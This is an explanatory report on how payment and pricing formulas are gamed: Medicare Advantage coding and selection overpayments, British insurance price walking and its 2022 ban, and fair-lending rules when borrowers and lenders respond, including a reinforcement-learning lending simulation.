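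A plan with 1,000 similar members would receive $11.2 million if it recorded diagnoses as traditional doctors do. If it also records the other 100 cases, it receives $11.55 million, or $3,500 more for each added diagnosis, although the members' care costs the same. Every diagnosis is correct, but the plan is overpaid because CMS fitted the formula to less complete records. Real payments are similar. MedPAC calculates that the 20 most common groups of conditions add an average of about $3,400 a year each.

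Refitting the formula to newer records from traditional Medicare won't correct this, because those records don't include the plans' diagnoses. Fitting it to the plans' own records would remove the error in the example, but MedPAC considers their records of members' care incomplete.

### Recording more diagnoses

Coding intensity is the extent to which an insurer or doctor records people's conditions as diagnosis codes. Plans can raise it in two ways that traditional Medicare rarely or never uses. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, explains that a plan can ask members about their health in a health risk assessment and report any conditions it finds, even if nobody treats them that year. The plan can also conduct a chart review, searching members' medical records for diagnoses that their doctors didn't submit. KFF found that chart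 reviews raised the payment for one in six members.

A chart review could remove mistaken diagnoses as well as add new ones, but Arnold Ventures' *Comments on the CY 2027 Medicare Advantage Advance Rate Notice* (2026) cites research in which chart reviews added diagnoses in 97 percent of cases. Arnold Ventures is a foundation that campaigns against overpayment and helped fund KFF's work.

Scores may be higher in private plans because the plans record more diagnoses or because sicker people join. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, separated these explanations using data on whole counties. If sicker people move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the average score rises in the plans and falls in traditional Medicare, but the county's average stays the same. If the county's average rises as the plans gain members, it is probably because the same people now have more recorded diagnoses.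 For example, if a tenth of a county's residents switched and their scores rose by 6 percent, the county's average would rise by about 0.6 percent. The method assumes that plans didn't grow fastest where people's health was getting worse.

Geruso and Layton found that people in private plans had diagnosis-based scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. An early account of the work, the University of Texas at Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015), notes that scores were highest at insurers closely integrated with doctors, such as physician-owned ones.

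Medicare Advantage plans add diagnoses to the government's data, while some drivers hide claims from their insurers. Both are gaming if the underlying cost stays the same. An added diagnosis could also lead to useful treatment, but under the formula the government pays the plan for the diagnosis whether or not it does.

### Attracting members who cost less than predicted

A plan can also profit by enrolling people who cost less than their risk scores predict, which is called favorable selection. Plans must accept everyone who applies, but they can use advertising, extra benefits and the doctors they include to influence who applies. Selection can happen without any effort by the plan. For instance, people who seldom see a doctor may care less about a restricted list of doctors.

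Until 2004, CMS based payments mainly on characteristics such as age and sex, which explained about 1 percent of the variation in people's costs. The new formula added diagnoses and explained 11 percent. Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, showed why a more accurate formula might not save money. Their example has equal numbers of healthy people, who cost $5,000 each, people with cancer in remission, who cost $6,000, and people in chemotherapy, who cost $13,000 (the paper gives no units, so thousands of dollars are assumed here).

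Suppose equal numbers of people are healthy, in remission from cancer, and in chemotherapy, and they cost $5,000, $6,000, and $13,000 each, respectively. If the government pays the average of $8,000 for everyone, a plan will seek out healthy people, and the government will overpay by $3,000 for each. If it pays $5,000 for healthy people and $9,500 for anyone with a cancer diagnosis, the plan will seek out people in remission, and the overpayment will rise to $3,500. The outcome depends on how much costs vary among people with the same diagnosis. If people in remission cost $7,000 and people in chemotherapy $12,000, the overpayment would fall to $2,500. But costs generally vary more among sicker people, so plans can make larger profits on some people with high risk scores.

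Brown and colleagues studied what happened after 2004 using a survey linked to Medicare records from 1994 to 2006, which included more than 1,500 moves from traditional Medicare to a private plan. They measured each person's costs and diagnoses in the year before the move, when the plan couldn't yet have affected either.

Before the formula changed, people who moved to Medicare Advantage had much lower risk scores than those who stayed in traditional Medicare. Afterwards, this difference shrank by about a third, which suggests that plans no longer avoided everyone with a serious diagnosis. But relative to their scores, people who moved after the change cost over $1,200 a year less than those who had moved before it. These changes roughly canceled out, so plans still attracted people who cost about as little as before, while Medicare now paid more for them. Brown and colleagues found no evidence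 that the overpayment had fallen, and their estimates suggest that it rose.

The study covers only people who switched from traditional Medicare, though they made up more than three quarters of new plan members. Its results may also apply only to the first years of the new formula. Studies of 2007 and 2008 differ on whether selection continued at the same level or weakened. It might have weakened once the government raised payments for all members, because plans then had less need to be selective about whom they enrolled.

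### The size of the overpayment

MedPAC estimates that in 2026 the government will pay Medicare Advantage plans $76 billion, or 14 percent, more than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare.

| Source of the difference | Estimated effect in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Favorable selection | +$57 billion |
| Coding intensity | +$22 billion |
| Payments before either effect | −$3 billion |

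MedPAC estimates selection by comparing people's costs in traditional Medicare, before they joined a plan, with the costs the formula predicted. It then estimates how the difference changes as members age, leave or die, and applies the result to members who were never in traditional Medicare. Using this method, MedPAC estimates that plan members in 2023 would have cost 9 percent less than predicted.

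To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC compares the risk scores of people who match on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution. It assumes that the matched groups are equally healthy on average and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding.

Insurers don't keep all of the $76 billion as profit. Nearly all plans bid below the local maximum, and the government returns part of the difference as a rebate, which averages $2,660 per member in 2026. Plans spend most of the rebate on extras such as dental care and lower charges. MedPAC estimates that the higher spending adds about $175 a year to other Medicare beneficiaries' premiums.

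Congress intended rebates to reward plans for cutting costs and improving quality, but recording more diagnoses can be worth more than either. In an example from MedPAC, three plans cover the same people at the same cost of $900 a month. Of the two plans with 3.5-star quality ratings, the one with a risk score of 0.97 gets a monthly rebate of $15, and the one that has raised its score to 1.03 gets $52. The third plan, with five stars and a score of 0.97, gets $49. The plan that recorded more diagnoses can therefore offer better extra benefits than the plan with the highest quality rating.

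The Medicare Advantage payment formula is a case of objective misspecification. CMS wanted it to make plans compete on the cost and quality of care, but designed it mainly to predict costs in traditional Medicare.

### Retraining the formula

The law requires CMS to reduce every plan's risk scores by at least 5.9 percent to allow for coding, and CMS has never made a larger cut. Because the cut is the same for every plan, it is too small for the plans that code most heavily and too large for others. In 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans whose coding intensity was below the cut.

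Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in V28, a new version of the formula. CMS refitted the regression to newer records, as in other retraining, but it also looked for diagnoses that private plans recorded much more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did, and removed them or limited their effect. It dropped angina and many of the codes for vascular disease, and gave diabetes the same weight with or without complications because plans had been reporting complications unusually often.

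Forcing the weights for different kinds of diabetes to be equal can only worsen the formula's fit to the records used to estimate it. But a plan no longer gains by recording a member's diabetes as a more serious kind. The change follows Frankel and Kartik's advice to give manipulable data less weight. Geruso had recommended the same for Medicare in 2015, according to the University of Texas at Austin.

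V28 had a large immediate effect. In *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, a MedPAC analysis, Johnson calculated 2024 risk scores under both the old formula and V28. Private plans' scores were 18 percent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare under the old formula and 9 percent above under V28. The insurers that had coded most heavily generally lost most. Relative scores fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points for insurers that had been 20 to 25 percent above traditional Medicare, but by only 1.6 points for those that had been slightly below it.

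Because CMS phased in V28 over three years, the gap in the scores it used for payment fell more slowly, from 17 percent in 2023 to 14 percent in 2024. MedPAC projects 12 percent for 2025 and 10 percent for 2026. These figures are before the statutory 5.9 percent cut to scores. After the cut, 2026 scores would still be about 4 percent too high, based on MedPAC's unrounded figures.

A new formula looks more accurate when tested on data from before insurers responded to it. According to KFF, CMS staff applied V28 to 2022 data and found that scores would have been only 1.5 to 2 percent too high after the cut, instead of 10 percent. But in 2022, plans were still searching for diagnoses that raised payments under the old formula. MedPAC's higher figure for 2026 accounts for growth in coding since then.

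MedPAC's projection may also be too low. The 2024 scores came from diagnoses made in 2023, before V28 affected any payment, so they can reflect little of the plans' response. For later years, MedPAC assumes that coding intensity will grow by 0.7 percentage points a year, its most recent rate under the old formula. But growth averaged about 1.6 points a year between 2019 and 2023, and MedPAC saw it speed up after CMS introduced an earlier formula in 2014, which also removed some diagnoses.

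Plans also adapted to the statutory cut. In *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, Correa and Patil point out that coding raised payments by about 4 percent in 2018 and 2019, when the 5.9 percent cut had just taken full effect, and by about 10 percent in 2022 and 2023. They report that companies already sell training, coding manuals and AI tools designed for V28. These products show that insurers are trying to adapt to V28, but don't yet show whether they have succeeded.

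Insurers can still use many diagnosis codes to raise their payments. Among the ten conditions that contributed most to the old gap, Johnson found that 70 percent of the difference in coding rates came from codes that V28 still counts, mainly for diabetes, heart failure, lung disease and severe obesity. As with any retraining, whether further revisions stabilize will depend on how strongly plans respond to each one.

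CMS has since directly restricted plans' use of chart reviews. From 2027, it will ignore diagnoses from "unlinked" reviews, which the plan hasn't tied to a particular visit or service. CMS expects this to reduce payments by 1.5 percent. KFF thinks the effect could be smaller, because insurers may work harder to link chart reviews to visits. Unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022, and V28 has already removed many of those diagnoses. CMS also proposed refitting the formula to more recent data for 2027, but left this out of the final rule.

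None of these changes targets favorable selection, which now accounts for most of the estimated overpayment. V28 might make selection worse. If a condition no longer raises the payment, plans have a reason to avoid people who need expensive treatment for it. MedPAC's estimate for 2026 couldn't reflect this, because its latest data on selection are from 2023.

### The dispute over MedPAC's method

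Insurers object that the comparison leaves out what the extra money buys. *MedPAC Analysis Highlights Progress, Still Needs to Account for Differences* (2026), from the Medicare Advantage advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, argues that MedPAC should account for members' extra benefits, lower out-of-pocket costs and better-coordinated care. MedPAC's chair and executive director have replied that these may matter for policy but don't change how much the government spends.

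The value of the spending on extra benefits remains unknown, and MedPAC says it lacks data on how much members use many of them. Insurers have warned that lower payments would force them to cut benefits, but so far they have absorbed most of the reduction. In the first two years of V28, according to an analysis that KFF cites, benefit cuts and higher charges to members amounted to 17 to 24 percent of the expected fall in payments.

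A more technical objection is that plan members may really be sicker than other people of the same age, sex and income, in which case MedPAC's method would count illness as coding. Johnson acknowledges this limitation. When MedPAC added other characteristics to the comparison, its overall estimate changed little. Other researchers using different methods have mostly found similar or slightly larger gaps.

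Laboratory tests and medical records provide a more direct check on whether plan members are sicker. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues (2025), which found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare after adjusting for age and sex. But a different study found that plans reported obesity for payment 96 percent more often than it was reported in traditional Medicare, and one stage of kidney disease 56 percent more often. Oseran and colleagues did find more diabetes among plan members, so real illness probably explains part of the gap in reported diabetes.

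The selection estimate has drawn more criticism, partly because MedPAC infers what plan members would have cost from records in traditional Medicare. The consultancy FTI, in a report that two insurance industry associations supported, argued that MedPAC should use data from the plans. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) replies that those data aren't complete enough, and that MedPAC has since dealt with several of FTI's other complaints, such as the exclusion of people with kidney failure. The article isn't neutral, since one of its two writers, Paul Ginsburg, was vice chair of MedPAC until 2022, and FTI had criticized a study they coauthored.

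The data company Inovalon, with industry support, concluded that plans attract people who cost more than predicted, the opposite of what MedPAC found. It compared 10,287 people who joined a private plan at about 65 with 35,243 similar people in traditional Medicare. But the people it studied were recent retirees who had been insured continuously for three years beforehand, and they are a poor guide to all plan members. Another Inovalon study found stronger favorable selection among people who joined at 65 than MedPAC had found.

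MedPAC also checks its estimates against the plans' own bids, which include their expected medical costs. If selection and coding had no effect, the 2026 bids would imply that plans provide the same care for 28 percent less than traditional Medicare. After MedPAC adjusts for both, the implied saving is 18 percent. Three recent studies estimated the actual saving at 12 to 16 percent, much closer to the adjusted figure than to the unadjusted one, though two used small, unrepresentative samples and the third covered only some kinds of care.

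## Loyalty pricing in British home and motor insurance, and its ban

An insurer that has estimated what a customer will cost still has to decide how much to add for profit. In price optimization, it bases that decision on a second model, which predicts how likely each customer is to renew at any given price. The insurer then chooses the price with the highest expected margin:

expected margin = (price − cost) × probability of renewing at that price

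Suppose Carol and David each cost £300 a year to insure (the numbers are invented). Both would certainly renew at £300, but as the price rises, the probability of renewal falls steadily, reaching zero at £900 for Carol and £500 for David. If the insurer adds a margin of £m, its expected margin is m × (1 − m/600) from Carol, which is highest when m is 300, and m × (1 − m/200) from David, which is highest when m is 100. It therefore charges Carol £600 and David £400 for the same risk. Each has a 50% chance of renewing, so the insurer expects £150 from Carol and £50 from David, or £200 in total. If it had to charge them both the same price, it could expect at most £150 in total.

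### How discounts and renewal increases feed each other

Insurers compete for these future margins by giving new customers a discount. If the insurer can't tell Carol and David apart when they apply, it expects to earn an average of £100 from each at the first renewal. It can charge each of them £200 in the first year, £100 less than each costs to insure, and still break even over two years.

Raising the price at each renewal for a customer who costs no more to insure is called price walking. Someone who switches insurers every year can keep paying £200, while Carol pays £600 because she stays. Some customers notice and start switching, so those who keep renewing are increasingly people like Carol. When the insurer retrains its renewal model on them, the model predicts that they will accept further increases. The extra income pays for bigger discounts for new customers, which give everyone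 else more reason to switch.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British insurers treat their customers, found that most of the firms it examined used loyalty pricing. According to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), firms sometimes sold new policies below cost and aimed to recover the loss at renewal. They constantly tested small price changes to see who would still buy or renew. The number of factors in their pricing models ranged from under 50 to over 400, and some of the factors that affected the margin, such as a customer's web browser, had no obvious connection with risk. Only one firm in the sample charged every customer the same margin.

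Price optimization can also erode the insurer's customer base. A single price of £450 would keep three quarters of the customers like Carol and a quarter of those like David. The optimized prices keep half of each, so the insurer loses more of the loyal customers who bring in the most profit. Miller and Moulder (2024), in *Optimal Illusion*, simulated this with 100,000 invented customers. An insurer that knew exactly how each customer would respond made 19 percent more profit in the first year than one that changed all prices equally. By the fifth year, with the same prices still in place, this advantage had fallen to 10 percent.

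The insurer can also choose the wrong target. Miller and Moulder compared maximizing profit for a given amount of risk with maximizing it for a given number of customers. With only the number of customers fixed, the most profitable strategy was to raise prices on large policies and replace the lost customers with people on small, cheap ones. This produced 14 percent more profit in the first year, but the insurer covered 3 percent less risk, and Miller and Moulder warn that its premium income would soon shrink.

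Retraining a model on optimized prices is also a problem because the biggest increases have gone to people who were likely to renew anyway, which makes increases look less harmful than they are. In one of Miller and Moulder's tests, a 10 percent increase would have cut an average customer's chance of renewing from 80 to about 75 percent, but the retrained model's estimate of price sensitivity implied about 77 percent. An insurer using that model made no more profit than one with uniform price changes. Training on randomly varied prices gave the right average sensitivity and a 7 percent gain in profit. The test was an extreme case because the model assumed that everyone was equally sensitive to price. A more flexible model did well even on the optimized data, though real insurers may struggle to include everything that influenced their past prices.

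### The overpayments and the rule against them

The FCA estimated that six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk. For a typical level of risk, new motor customers paid £285 and customers of more than five years paid £370, according to the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025).

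Some of the £1.2 billion a year paid for other customers' discounts, so banning the practice would save customers less than that overall. But insurers spent a lot of it competing for new customers. The FCA estimated that attracting new customers cost £2.3 billion a year, which insurers had to recover through higher prices. The discounts also didn't reliably go to people who needed them. In the FCA's consumer research, one in three people who paid high prices showed a sign of vulnerability, such as having little money to fall back on.

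Since January 1, 2022, British home and motor insurers have not been allowed to quote renewing customers more than they would quote the same people as new customers. Competition for new customers therefore also protects people who renew without comparing prices. Insurers also have less reason to sell the first year at a loss, since they can no longer recover the loss by charging customers more for staying. People who switch every year may therefore pay more than before.

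The same package of rules made it easier to cancel automatic renewal and required products to offer fair value. The FCA expected the pricing rule to save customers £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion in motor insurance. It first published a total of £3.7 billion but corrected the figure after finding an error in its code, according to its *General insurance pricing practices market study*.

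The rule bans price walking but not price optimization. An insurer may still add a larger margin for one customer than for another if it would do the same if both were new customers. Miller's *The pricing games we play* defends this partial approach on the grounds that optimization lowers some people's prices as well as raising others'. Huang's *The Price of Loyalty* points out that a common economic argument for such pricing is weak in insurance. Discounts for price-sensitive travelers can fill airline seats that would otherwise be empty, but most people buy insurance anyway, often because the law requires it, and each extra policy brings substantial costs.

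### Prices after the ban

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), economists at the FCA, studied the effects of the rules in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. They collected data on about a tenth of the policies that 16 home and 13 motor insurers sold between 2019 and early 2024. These firms had about 80 percent of the home market and 57 percent of the motor market.

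| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £177 | £222 |
| Home, existing customers | £272 | £272 |
| Motor, new customers | £458 | £569 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437 | £460 |

In home insurance, the gap between what existing and new customers paid almost halved, from £95 to £49. In motor insurance, new customers already paid £21 more than existing ones, and the gap grew to £109. Chan and colleagues count the motor result as a success too, because existing motor customers are safer on average and had been paying too much relative to their risk.

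The insurers' expected margins are better evidence, since they allow for these differences in risk. Before the ban, margins rose steeply with the number of years a customer stayed, and afterwards they still rose, but much less. Chan and colleagues explain that people who first choose a policy for reasons other than price tend to pay a higher margin and are also less likely to leave, so average margins can rise with tenure even if every renewal price follows the rule. The FCA found some breaches, mostly caused by technical errors, such as a system that failed to update a customer's details.

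To find out whether the ban lowered prices overall, the researchers had to separate its effect from inflation, which was high at the time. The ban covered every insurer, so they had no unaffected group to compare against. They sorted policies into groups with the same insurer, seller, sales channel and type of cover, and measured how fast the margin in each group had risen with the length of time customers stayed before the ban. Insurers had to change prices a lot in groups where the margin had risen steeply, and hardly at all where it had been flat. If the ban lowered prices, they should have fallen in the steep groups relative to the flat ones.

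In motor insurance, the estimated effect was a fall of £6.63 per policy, with a 95 percent confidence interval of £0.68 to £12.59. Across 27.9 million policies, this is about £185 million a year, or £1.6 billion over ten years after discounting future savings. The ten-year estimate is below the forecast of £2.5 billion, but its range of £163 million to £3.0 billion includes the forecast. In home insurance, Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. They suggest that home insurers may face less competition, or that the effect was too small for their method to detect.

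The motor estimate is fragile. The technical annex reports four other versions of the calculation, which treat extreme prices, customer characteristics or the measure of price walking differently. All four also show a fall in price, but none of the falls is statistically significant. The stated range is probably too narrow as well, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the estimates of each group's earlier price walking.

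The comparison also depends on steep and flat groups being alike in other ways. Price comparison websites sold 42 percent of the policies in groups with above-average price walking but 5 percent in the others. Prices in the two kinds of group moved in parallel before the ban, which supports the comparison, but the websites could have affected prices differently afterwards. Insurers with flat margins may also have raised their prices once their rivals stopped offering such large discounts, which would make the ban look more effective than it was.

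Separate estimates for new and existing motor customers are another reason for caution. The ban should have raised new customers' prices most in the groups where insurers had relied most on early discounts. But in the FCA's technical annex, new customers' prices in those groups fell relative to other groups, and by more than existing customers' prices did. Something other than the ban, perhaps competition on comparison websites, may therefore explain part of the result.

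The ban had little effect on how many people left their insurer. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of customers who didn't renew fell from 26 to 25 percent in home insurance and rose from 39 to 40 percent in motor. Long-standing customers became less likely to leave and newer ones more likely. Chan and colleagues had predicted this pattern, because staying with an insurer no longer cost as much and switching was easier. But they couldn't measure the time people spent comparing prices, so the expected savings from less switching are unconfirmed.

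Complying with the whole package initially cost small insurers an average of £5.0 million, more than twice the forecast of £2.2 million. Large insurers spent £6.3 million, less than the forecast of £9.4 million. Yearly costs were higher than forecast for both, at £0.8 million instead of £0.3 million for small insurers and £1.2 million instead of £0.7 million for large ones. Only some firms answered these questions, and those with high costs may have been more likely to answer.

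### Whether insurers made policies thinner instead

An insurer that can't raise the renewal price can protect its margin by covering less. The FCA warned in 2019 that firms might do this, and that they might sell more optional extras of little value.

Chan and colleagues found that the maximum payout in home insurance rose for most customers, especially long-standing ones. But in motor insurance, the compulsory excess, the part of each claim that the customer must pay, also rose. Even a modest increase could offset the small estimated price saving. If one driver in ten claims each year, an excess £66 higher would roughly cancel out the average saving of £6.63. The researchers didn't test whether the ban caused the rise in excesses, and their price estimate doesn't adjust for it.

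They also checked whether insurers had removed features such as windscreen cover or legal services from standard policies, a practice critics call hollowing out. The share of policies with each feature hardly changed. But the comparison website Go.Compare reported that the number of "essentials" car policies, which offer less cover at a lower price, had almost tripled since the ban began.

Fairer Finance, a consumer group, argued that the FCA should accept that the ban had helped to raise prices and speed up "hollowing out", the removal of cover from policies. It complained that many car policies no longer included windscreen cover and that customers often didn't realize how much a replacement would cost. But it acknowledged that the ban's effect was hard to separate from inflation's.

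The FCA says that its data show no hollowing out, and that households may have wanted cheaper insurance as their other bills rose. Chan and colleagues admit that their sample could have missed a wider change. A quarter of the firms in the sample had not offered essentials policies by 2024, and two others had introduced them before the ban. The evaluation therefore can't rule out the critics' explanation.

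An insurer can also use new products to get around the pricing rule. It can attract new customers with a cheap "bronze" policy while existing customers keep paying more for a similar policy, renamed "silver". Or it can run several brands, launching each at a low price and raising the price for everyone once enough people have joined. Each brand charges new and existing customers the same, but people who stay pay more over time. The FCA says it will judge such cases individually, since an insurer may have good reasons for offering a cheaper product.

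### West Virginia's warning

Many US states have a broader rule, which requires differences in premiums to reflect differences in cost. Under it, an insurer couldn't charge Carol more than David even when both were new customers. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Reminds Insurers* (2016) reported that Virginia was the 19th US jurisdiction to notify insurers of limits on price optimization.

In October 2026, the West Virginia Offices of the Insurance Commissioner issued a similar bulletin, warning that some home and motor insurers in the state might be using price optimization. Rabb (2026), in *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?*, reported that the bulletin described this as varying rates for reasons other than risk, including by predicting how customers would respond to a price. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, said no US property and casualty insurer did this,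 and State Farm, one of the state's largest property insurers, denied using it. When the article was published in December, the commissioner had not explained what prompted the warning, and Insurance Journal had asked for records of any complaints.

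## Anti-discrimination rules when customers and firms respond

A rule that premiums must follow costs would still let an insurer charge young men more than young women, since young men have more expensive accidents on average. Anti-discrimination rules may forbid such price differences even when they reflect costs. A regulator can check whether today's prices satisfy a rule, but customers and firms then respond to the rule, and their responses can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off.

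### Banning inputs, equalizing outcomes and testing for proxies

The simplest rule bans an input. US lenders, for example, may not use an applicant's race or sex to decide on a loan. But a ban doesn't ensure that the remaining inputs predict equally well for everyone. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 by a US online platform whose automated pricing model didn't use race or sex.

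If a lender judges risk correctly, its loans to each group should earn similar returns, apart from any extra return it wants for taking on more risk. On the platform, loans to women earned 9.1 percent a year, compared with 8.3 percent for men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their risk, women were therefore paying too much and Black borrowers too little. The platform wanted higher returns on riskier loans, but this couldn't explain the gaps, because men and Black borrowers were among the riskiest groups and their loans earned less.

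The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a similar model on the same inputs. Their model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors, but a lender that did this would break US fair-lending law. They estimated race and sex from names and addresses, and did not account for whether the price of a loan affected defaults. If overcharging caused some of the women's defaults, the model overestimated their risk by more than the audit shows.

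Another kind of rule sets a target for outcomes. It might require a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group, which computer scientists call demographic parity. Or it might require equal approval rates only among people who would repay, which they call equal opportunity. A lender can't directly observe whether it meets the second target, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

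A regulator can also require firms to test for proxies, which are permitted inputs that stand in for a banned one. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, or deciding on the basis of race or sex itself, from disparate impact, or using a neutral practice that produces unequal results without a good enough reason. As Coots and colleagues summarize the case law, a borrower who claims disparate impact must show that a specific practice causes a statistically significant gap between groups. The lender must then justify the practice, and courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification, so a lender couldn't defend a gap by showing that one group shops around less.

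Auditors often start with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio is 0.8. The ratio doesn't show whether the lender treated women worse or whether a larger share of the women who applied than of the men were high risks.

### How equal approval rates can lower credit scores

A lender can meet a target for equal approval rates by making loans that people can't repay. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modeled what one round of lending does to a group's credit scores. They assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes off 150. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change is

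75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

Lending raises borrowers' average score only if their probability of repaying, p, is above two-thirds. Lending to people who repay 60 percent of the time would therefore lower their average score by 15 points, although most of them would repay.

If a default costs the lender four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only on borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent. A lender that maximizes profit therefore refuses people whose chance is between 67 and 80 percent, even though a loan would raise their scores on average. A rule that makes it lend more can help the group up to a point.

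In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group and 900 from a larger group. In the smaller group, 20 people have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 20 have a 70 percent chance and 60 have a 40 percent chance. In the larger group, 720 people have a 90 percent chance and 180 have a 40 percent chance. The lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default.

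| Lending policy | Approval rate in the smaller group | Change in its mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 20% | +10.5 |
| Lend to everyone whose score should rise | 40% | +12 |
| Maximize profit with equal approval rates | 80% | −12 |

If the lender equalized approval rates by approving fewer people in the larger group, it would lose nine good loans, worth $4,500 in expected profit, for each percentage point. Approving one more risky applicant in the smaller group costs it only $2,000. It therefore keeps lending to 80 percent of the larger group and raises the smaller group's approval rate to match, though 40 of the new borrowers will probably default.

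Liu and colleagues ran their model on the 2003 sample of US credit scores that Milli and colleagues also used, with a population that was 18 percent Black and 82 percent white. When a default cost the lender four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the mean score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times the profit, the lender approved so few people that equal rates did no harm. Equal opportunity did no harm in either case. But Liu and colleagues proved that in other populations equal opportunity can lower scores and can even lead a lender to approve fewer disadvantaged applicants than it would without the rule.

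The rules do less harm if scores underestimate a group's ability to repay, because the lender is then refusing many people who could repay a loan. Regulators would need to measure this error for each group and lender. At the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, scores overestimated Black borrowers' ability to repay.

Liu and colleagues also considered dropping the equality target and choosing the approvals that raise the disadvantaged group's scores most, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, that would mean approving 40 percent of the smaller group. This approach requires a good forecast of how a loan affects each borrower, and theirs was simple. It assumes score changes of 75 and 150 points, no change in an applicant's average score after a refusal, and a chance of repaying that doesn't depend on the loan's terms. The model therefore leaves out self-fulfilling default, which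 could make either a refusal or an expensive loan more harmful.

### When one group finds gaming harder

The lending example so far assumes that people don't change their features to get a loan. If they do, a single cutoff for everyone can favor the group that can do so more easily. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) studied a firm that has to use the same rule for two groups, when gaming the rule is harder for one of them. It may take that group more money, time or knowledge. In the Kenyan phone experiment, this difficulty varied widely between individuals.

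In the earlier example, applicants would add up to 20 points at $20 each to get a loan, so a cutoff of 720 picked out everyone with a natural score of 700 or more. Suppose this is true of group A, but each point costs members of group B $40, so they will add only up to 10. A cutoff of 710 would pick out exactly the members of group B with natural scores of 700 or more, but the lender isn't allowed to use different cutoffs for the two groups.

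With a cutoff of 715, the lender accepts unqualified people in group A with natural scores from 695 to 699 and refuses qualified people in group B with natural scores from 700 to 704. Moving the cutoff changes the number of each kind of error, but anyone wrongly accepted is still in group A and anyone wrongly refused is still in group B. Hu and colleagues proved that this holds for any sensible cutoff, and that it extends to several features if costs rise in proportion to the changes people make. More data wouldn't help, because the lender in their model already knows everyone's costs.

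Hu and colleagues found that a subsidy meant to help group B, such as paying for advice on credit scores, can make both groups worse off. Suppose the lender has set its cutoff at 710 because it particularly wants to avoid refusing good borrowers. It then pays half of group B's costs, so adding a point costs an applicant $20 in either group. A cutoff of 720 now sorts everyone correctly, so the lender adopts it.

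A person in group B with a score of 705 used to need 5 more points to get a loan, at $40 each, or $200. With the subsidy, they need 15 more points at $20 each, or $300. Someone at 715 used to get the loan without doing anything and now pays $100. Nobody in group B pays less than before, and nobody who was refused before now gets a loan. In group A, people with scores from 690 to 699 lose their loans, and many of the others must spend more to keep theirs. Only the lender can benefit, and only if its better accuracy is worth more than the subsidy costs.

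The result applies to gaming, where a higher score doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. A subsidy that helped people in group B pay off debts might reduce their risk, and they could gain from it even if the cutoff rose. As with the credit-builder loans in St. Louis, a regulator would have to measure repayment as well as scores to find out whether the subsidy had reduced risk or only raised scores.

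### A simulation of long-run lending

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) extended the question from one round of lending to many. The simulation has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with characteristics based on a public dataset of incomes. In each round, some apply for loans, and the lender approves or refuses each application. Borrowers who repay become wealthier. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently had loans approved, so a group that the lender keeps refusing gradually stops applying.

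The lender is a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error which decisions earn the most reward. Palit and colleagues compared a standard learning method with one that accounts for how its decisions change future applications. They gave each lender a goal that combined profit with fairness. Some goals measured fairness by comparing men's and women's average wealth, and others by comparing approval rates for men and women who would repay. Each lender trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds and then operated for 3,000 more, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

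The table shows three goals for the lender that allowed for people's responses, with money in the simulation's own units.

| Lender's goal | Total profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal approval rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

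The penalty for unequal approval rates made little difference because the lender soon equalized the rates, which reduced the penalty to almost nothing. Men started out wealthier, so they applied more often. They eventually made four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each episode peaked at about 5 to 7 percent and then fell to 1.8 percent. The approval rates did not show this decline because they were equal among the people who still applied.

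The penalty for unequal wealth kept working because the wealth gap tended to reopen as richer people applied more. It cost the lender about a third of its profit. Nearly everyone received a loan at some point under the penalty, while 15 to 26 percent of each group never received one under the goals based on approval rates.

The lender's specific goal mattered as much as the choice to measure wealth. When the lender aimed to raise the poorer group's wealth or both groups' total wealth, women's wealth grew roughly seven to ten times as fast as men's, so the inequality largely reversed. The standard learner usually ended up approving almost everyone. With the penalty for unequal wealth, it also overshot, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's.

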